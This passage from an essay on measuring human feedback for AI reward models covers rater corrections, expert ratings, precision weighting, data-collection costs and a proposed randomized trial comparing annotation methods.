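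If users who initially scored the reply 75 later said it had made things worse, the instrument would be measuring first impressions, and more data would not fix that. The developer would also need to contact a random sample of users who ignored the follow-up, since people whose problem went away may not bother to answer.

A manual records the results, the exact instructions, the scoring rule and the history of each item. A version number can show whether old evidence still applies. Version 1.1 might correct the spacing on a screen, while version 2.0 would change the wording, response options or timing and need new evidence. Each stored rating should include the version number, a code for the rater, the time, the position of the reply on the screen and how long the rater had been working.

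### The version for experts

A nurse or a lawyer would judge the same replies with different questions.

| The user reports | The expert judges |
|---|---|
| How much of the question the reply dealt with | How much of the question the reply dealt with |
| What she still needed to find out | Which steps or warnings the reply left out |
| Whether she found anything false | The most serious error found after checking |
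| How the tone affected her | No question |

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) says that developers often leave experts to decide for themselves what makes a reply good, and warns that even experts take shortcuts when they judge citations. It suggests giving them clear criteria and tools that show the relevant passage of a source.

A confidence question would also help. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 people compared pairs of long reports and could mark their confidence as low, medium or high. The researchers used low confidence only to flag pairs to be judged again. They set no weights for the criteria because they wanted to learn how people trade them off.

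Experts differ in severity, so the developer needs linking responses for them too. *VetScore* (2026) used a many-facet Rasch model to estimate how much harm each claim in a veterinary answer could do and how sensitive each annotator was to harm. The model estimated separate thresholds for each annotator, which allowed for an annotator who was quick to call a claim slightly harmful but slow to call it very harmful.

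The developer should store user and expert scores separately, because averaging them can hide serious errors that experts find in replies users rate highly. If two experts disagree too often about the same replies (reliability below 0.70), the developer should revise the expert items before using them to correct other people's ratings.

### From scores to a training signal

Developers often train on a single label per pair, such as the majority's choice. The label is then A whether three of five raters prefer A or all five do.

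With a Rasch model, the developer instead estimates each response's level and the standard error of that estimate. The reward model then learns to predict the difference in level between two responses, and precise estimates count for more:

loss = sum of (predicted difference − estimated difference)² / (SE of A² + SE of B²)

Suppose response A scores 0.8 above response B in each of two pairs. In the first pair, each response has a few ratings and a standard error of 0.8. In the second, each has four times as many ratings and a standard error of 0.4. The second pair gets four times the weight, whereas a majority label treats the two pairs alike. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that A is really better is 76% in the first pair and 92% in the second.

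Weighting by precision would reduce the influence of replies in languages with few raters, and of replies so good or bad that nearly everyone gives them the same score, because their standard errors are large. To limit this drawback, the developer could collect more ratings of such replies or set a minimum weight.

#### Corrections for individual raters

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for the way each rater uses a scale. The method estimates a rater's habits from her own ratings, then moves the estimate towards the average rater according to how uncertain it is:

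trust in the rater's own estimate = variance between raters / (variance between raters + error variance of her estimate)

Suppose a rater seems to score everything 20 points too high, and the variance between raters is 100. If she has given only a few ratings and the error variance is 300, the weight on this estimate is 0.25 and the correction is 5 points. If she has given many and the error variance is 25, the weight is 0.8 and the correction is 16 points.

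On the scores of 1,394 PRISM participants, this correction reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 to 23.3 points (8.6%). Fitting each participant separately, without moving the fits towards the average, reduced it to 23.7. Part of the gain remained when Raj scrambled the reward model's scores, so some of it came from learning which participants gave generous scores rather than which replies were good. The share of correctly predicted choices stayed at 68.3%, as expected, because stretching or shifting one person's scale doesn't change which of two replies she puts first.

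*RE-PO* (2025) instead estimates each rater's reliability while the model trains. Among 227 annotators, it found a group with low reliability and gave their choices less weight. A rater's estimated reliability falls when her choices conflict with what the model has learned so far, so someone with a firm minority view could look unreliable. Hidden repeats avoid this mistake because they compare her choices with her own earlier ones.

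#### Rubrics and AI judges

Developers can also have an AI judge score each response against a written rubric. This is cheap, and it shows which criteria a response failed. But somebody has to choose the criteria and their weights, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggests that the weights should come from users. An AI judge asked to pick the better reply matched participants' strong preferences 59.6% of the time. Agreement rose to 72.8% when an AI scored features of the replies and a statistical model learned each feature's weight from other participants' choices.

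The test used only 291 comparisons, but a 13-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Rubrics and human feedback are therefore better seen as complementary. A rubric can apply users' priorities to millions of replies, provided someone has measured those priorities properly.

### Item banks and shorter questionnaires

Answering five items about each of two replies is a lot of work, and tired raters answer carelessly. Clinical researchers limit this burden with item banks. The FDA defines an item bank as a collection of items that measure the same concept and fit one statistical model, so any selection gives a score on the same scale. In adaptive testing, a computer chooses each item based on the answers so far. PROMIS, a set of health questionnaires developed with US government funding, works this way. Its depression bank has 28 items, but most patients need to answer only a few.

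The saving comes from skipping questions with predictable answers. Under the Rasch model, a yes-or-no item adds information equal to p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of a "yes". An item with even odds adds 0.25, while one with an 88% chance of "yes" adds only about 0.105. Four items with even odds are therefore nearly as informative as ten with an 88% chance of "yes".

A developer could build such a bank for clarity, but it wouldn't work for helpfulness as a whole, because the items in a composite can't replace one another. If a computer skipped the accuracy question because a reply had seemed clear, it would miss errors stated confidently, which matter most. For a composite, the developer could ask each user two of the five items, chosen at random. That would be enough to compare two chatbots' average scores, though not to score each reply fully.

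### The bill for 100,000 comparisons

Suppose a developer buys 100,000 comparisons and adds 3% hidden repeats and 2% linking comparisons. Each comparison takes two minutes. The supplier for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which collected the preferences of 3,603 people in five countries, set rates of $28 to $90 an hour depending on country and education.

| | Comparisons | Hours | Cost at $28 an hour | Cost at $90 an hour |
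|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons | 100,000 | 3,333 | $93,300 | $300,000 |
| Hidden repeats | 3,000 | 100 | $2,800 | $9,000 |
| Linking comparisons | 2,000 | 67 | $1,900 | $6,000 |
| Total | 105,000 | 3,500 | $98,000 | $315,000 |

The checks add 5%. With 3,000 repeats, the developer would be able to estimate how often raters repeat their choices, to within about 2 percentage points overall or about 5 points for each of ten topics. The tighter linking budget would pay for 200 raters on each of ten pairs, or 40 on each of 50.

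The items cost more than the checks. If answering all five items about both replies adds two minutes to a comparison, including them in every comparison would double the cost. The developer could instead ask for an overall choice in every comparison and add the items to only 5% of them, which would take another 167 hours. That sample would show how the overall choices relate to coverage, accuracy and tone.

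Some of the cost comes before collection starts. Fifty one-hour interviews, a one-hour pilot with 400 people and a ten-minute follow-up with 1,500 users take 700 hours, which would cost between $19,600 and $63,000 in pay. The researchers' own time would probably cost more than that. A large developer can spread the expense over several contracts, but a university group with one small dataset can't. The FDA encourages companies to share new instruments for this reason, and AI developers could do the same. Ghafouri and colleagues treat cost as a matter of efficient design, and nobody yet knows how little checking would be enough to improve the data.

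### Fast-changing models and less human feedback

Clinical instruments take years to develop, while a chatbot may change several times in one year, so a developer could not repeat every study for every release. Most of the work doesn't need repeating, because what people mean by help with a tenancy dispute, for example, changes slowly, and so does the way they read a question about it.

Some evidence must be collected again for each model. For each release, the developer should check the share of top scores and how many known errors raters catch, which takes days. The two-week follow-up can run alongside a six-week collection contract. If the follow-up shows that early scores no longer predict benefit, the developer will have trained one model on poor data rather than a whole series.

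A second practical objection is that human feedback is in decline, so the effort comes too late. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this may happen, but point out that preferences remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. AI judges also inherit whatever the human data contain. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering preference pairs with AI judges alone improved a reward model by 0.1 points, which may be chance. When the judges also saw similar pairs that people had labelled carefully, the result was 0.9 points better. If a few thousand human labels steer millions of AI labels, an error in the human labels spreads further than it used to, which strengthens the case for checking them.

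### Evidence that better feedback trains better models

The most serious objection is that a validated instrument might make no difference to the trained model. No published experiment seems to have compared a model trained on feedback from a psychometrically validated instrument with one trained on ordinary feedback. *Users as Annotators* (2025) says that the effect of annotation quality on later performance "can be difficult to measure".

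Liu and colleagues came closest. They started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and had the same people check preference pairs in three ways.

| What the raters had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| The above, plus AI-written notes on the task, the qualities wanted and how to judge that pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| A full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants for checking | 74.2 | +3.2 |

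Each method used a different set of pairs. When Liu and colleagues trained reward models on the three sets beforehand, the results differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain could be due to the pairs. The last gain is too large for the pairs to explain. Liu and colleagues also found that 12 million extra pairs without this kind of curation did not improve on the starting model, which is evidence against the idea that scale alone will make up for poor data.

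This is good evidence that careful rating helps, but most of the benefit came from letting people look things up. The experiment had no cognitive interviews, DIF tests or delayed outcomes, and it measured success on benchmarks rather than with users. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, pretrained reward models from the same Skywork series predicted participants' strong preferences only 58.8% of the time, little better than always guessing the more common choice. Those participants were judging how replies used their personal information, which the Skywork models had not learned to assess.

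In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, training people and changing the question brought their choices significantly closer to the formula the researchers had assumed. This evidence is relevant but weaker because the task was a simple grid world.

Raj also trained a small language model with and without the correction for raters' use of the scale. The uncorrected reward collapsed once the model had moved some distance from its starting point, while the corrected one did not. But rescaling a reward also changes its strength relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting point, so gentler training might explain part of the result.

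### A trial that would answer the question

A direct test would randomly assign raters to one of three tasks, all with the same prompts and responses:

| Group | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Choose the more helpful response, with a one-sentence definition |
| 2 | Make the same choice with detailed instructions and search tools |
| 3 | Use the same instructions and tools with the validated items, hidden repeats, linking responses and weighting by precision |

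The second group is essential because a win for the third could otherwise be due entirely to the search tools, which probably produced much of the gain in the Skywork experiment. All groups should receive the same number of paid hours, rather than produce the same number of comparisons, so that the result accounts for the time the extra items take. Each task also needs several separate teams of raters, perhaps four, and a model trained on each team's data, because a single unusually careful team could decide the result.

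The researchers should judge the trained chatbots on separate measures, since the simple choice and the new instrument could each favour models trained on its own kind of data. New users would bring their own questions, receive replies from one chatbot without knowing which, and report two weeks later whether they had managed to do what they wanted. Experts would separately count serious errors. Before starting, the researchers would publish their analysis plan and state which main outcome they will use.

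To detect a rise from 60% to 65% in the share of users who succeeded, the trial would need about 1,500 users per task if each asked one question. If each user asked ten questions, the trial would need fewer users but more conversations, because one person's outcomes tend to resemble one another. At a correlation of 0.1, it would need about 2,850 conversations per task, from 285 users. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Korn and Homan, 2026) found that analyses which ignore such correlation among one annotator's ratings produce p-values that are much too small. The analysis would also have to allow for differences between the four teams, which could raise the number of users or teams needed.

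If the second and third groups' chatbots helped users equally often, developers could use just clear instructions and search tools when collecting training data, and keep the full instrument for evaluating finished models. If the third group's chatbot helped users more often despite having fewer comparisons to learn from, the instrument would be worth using in training too.
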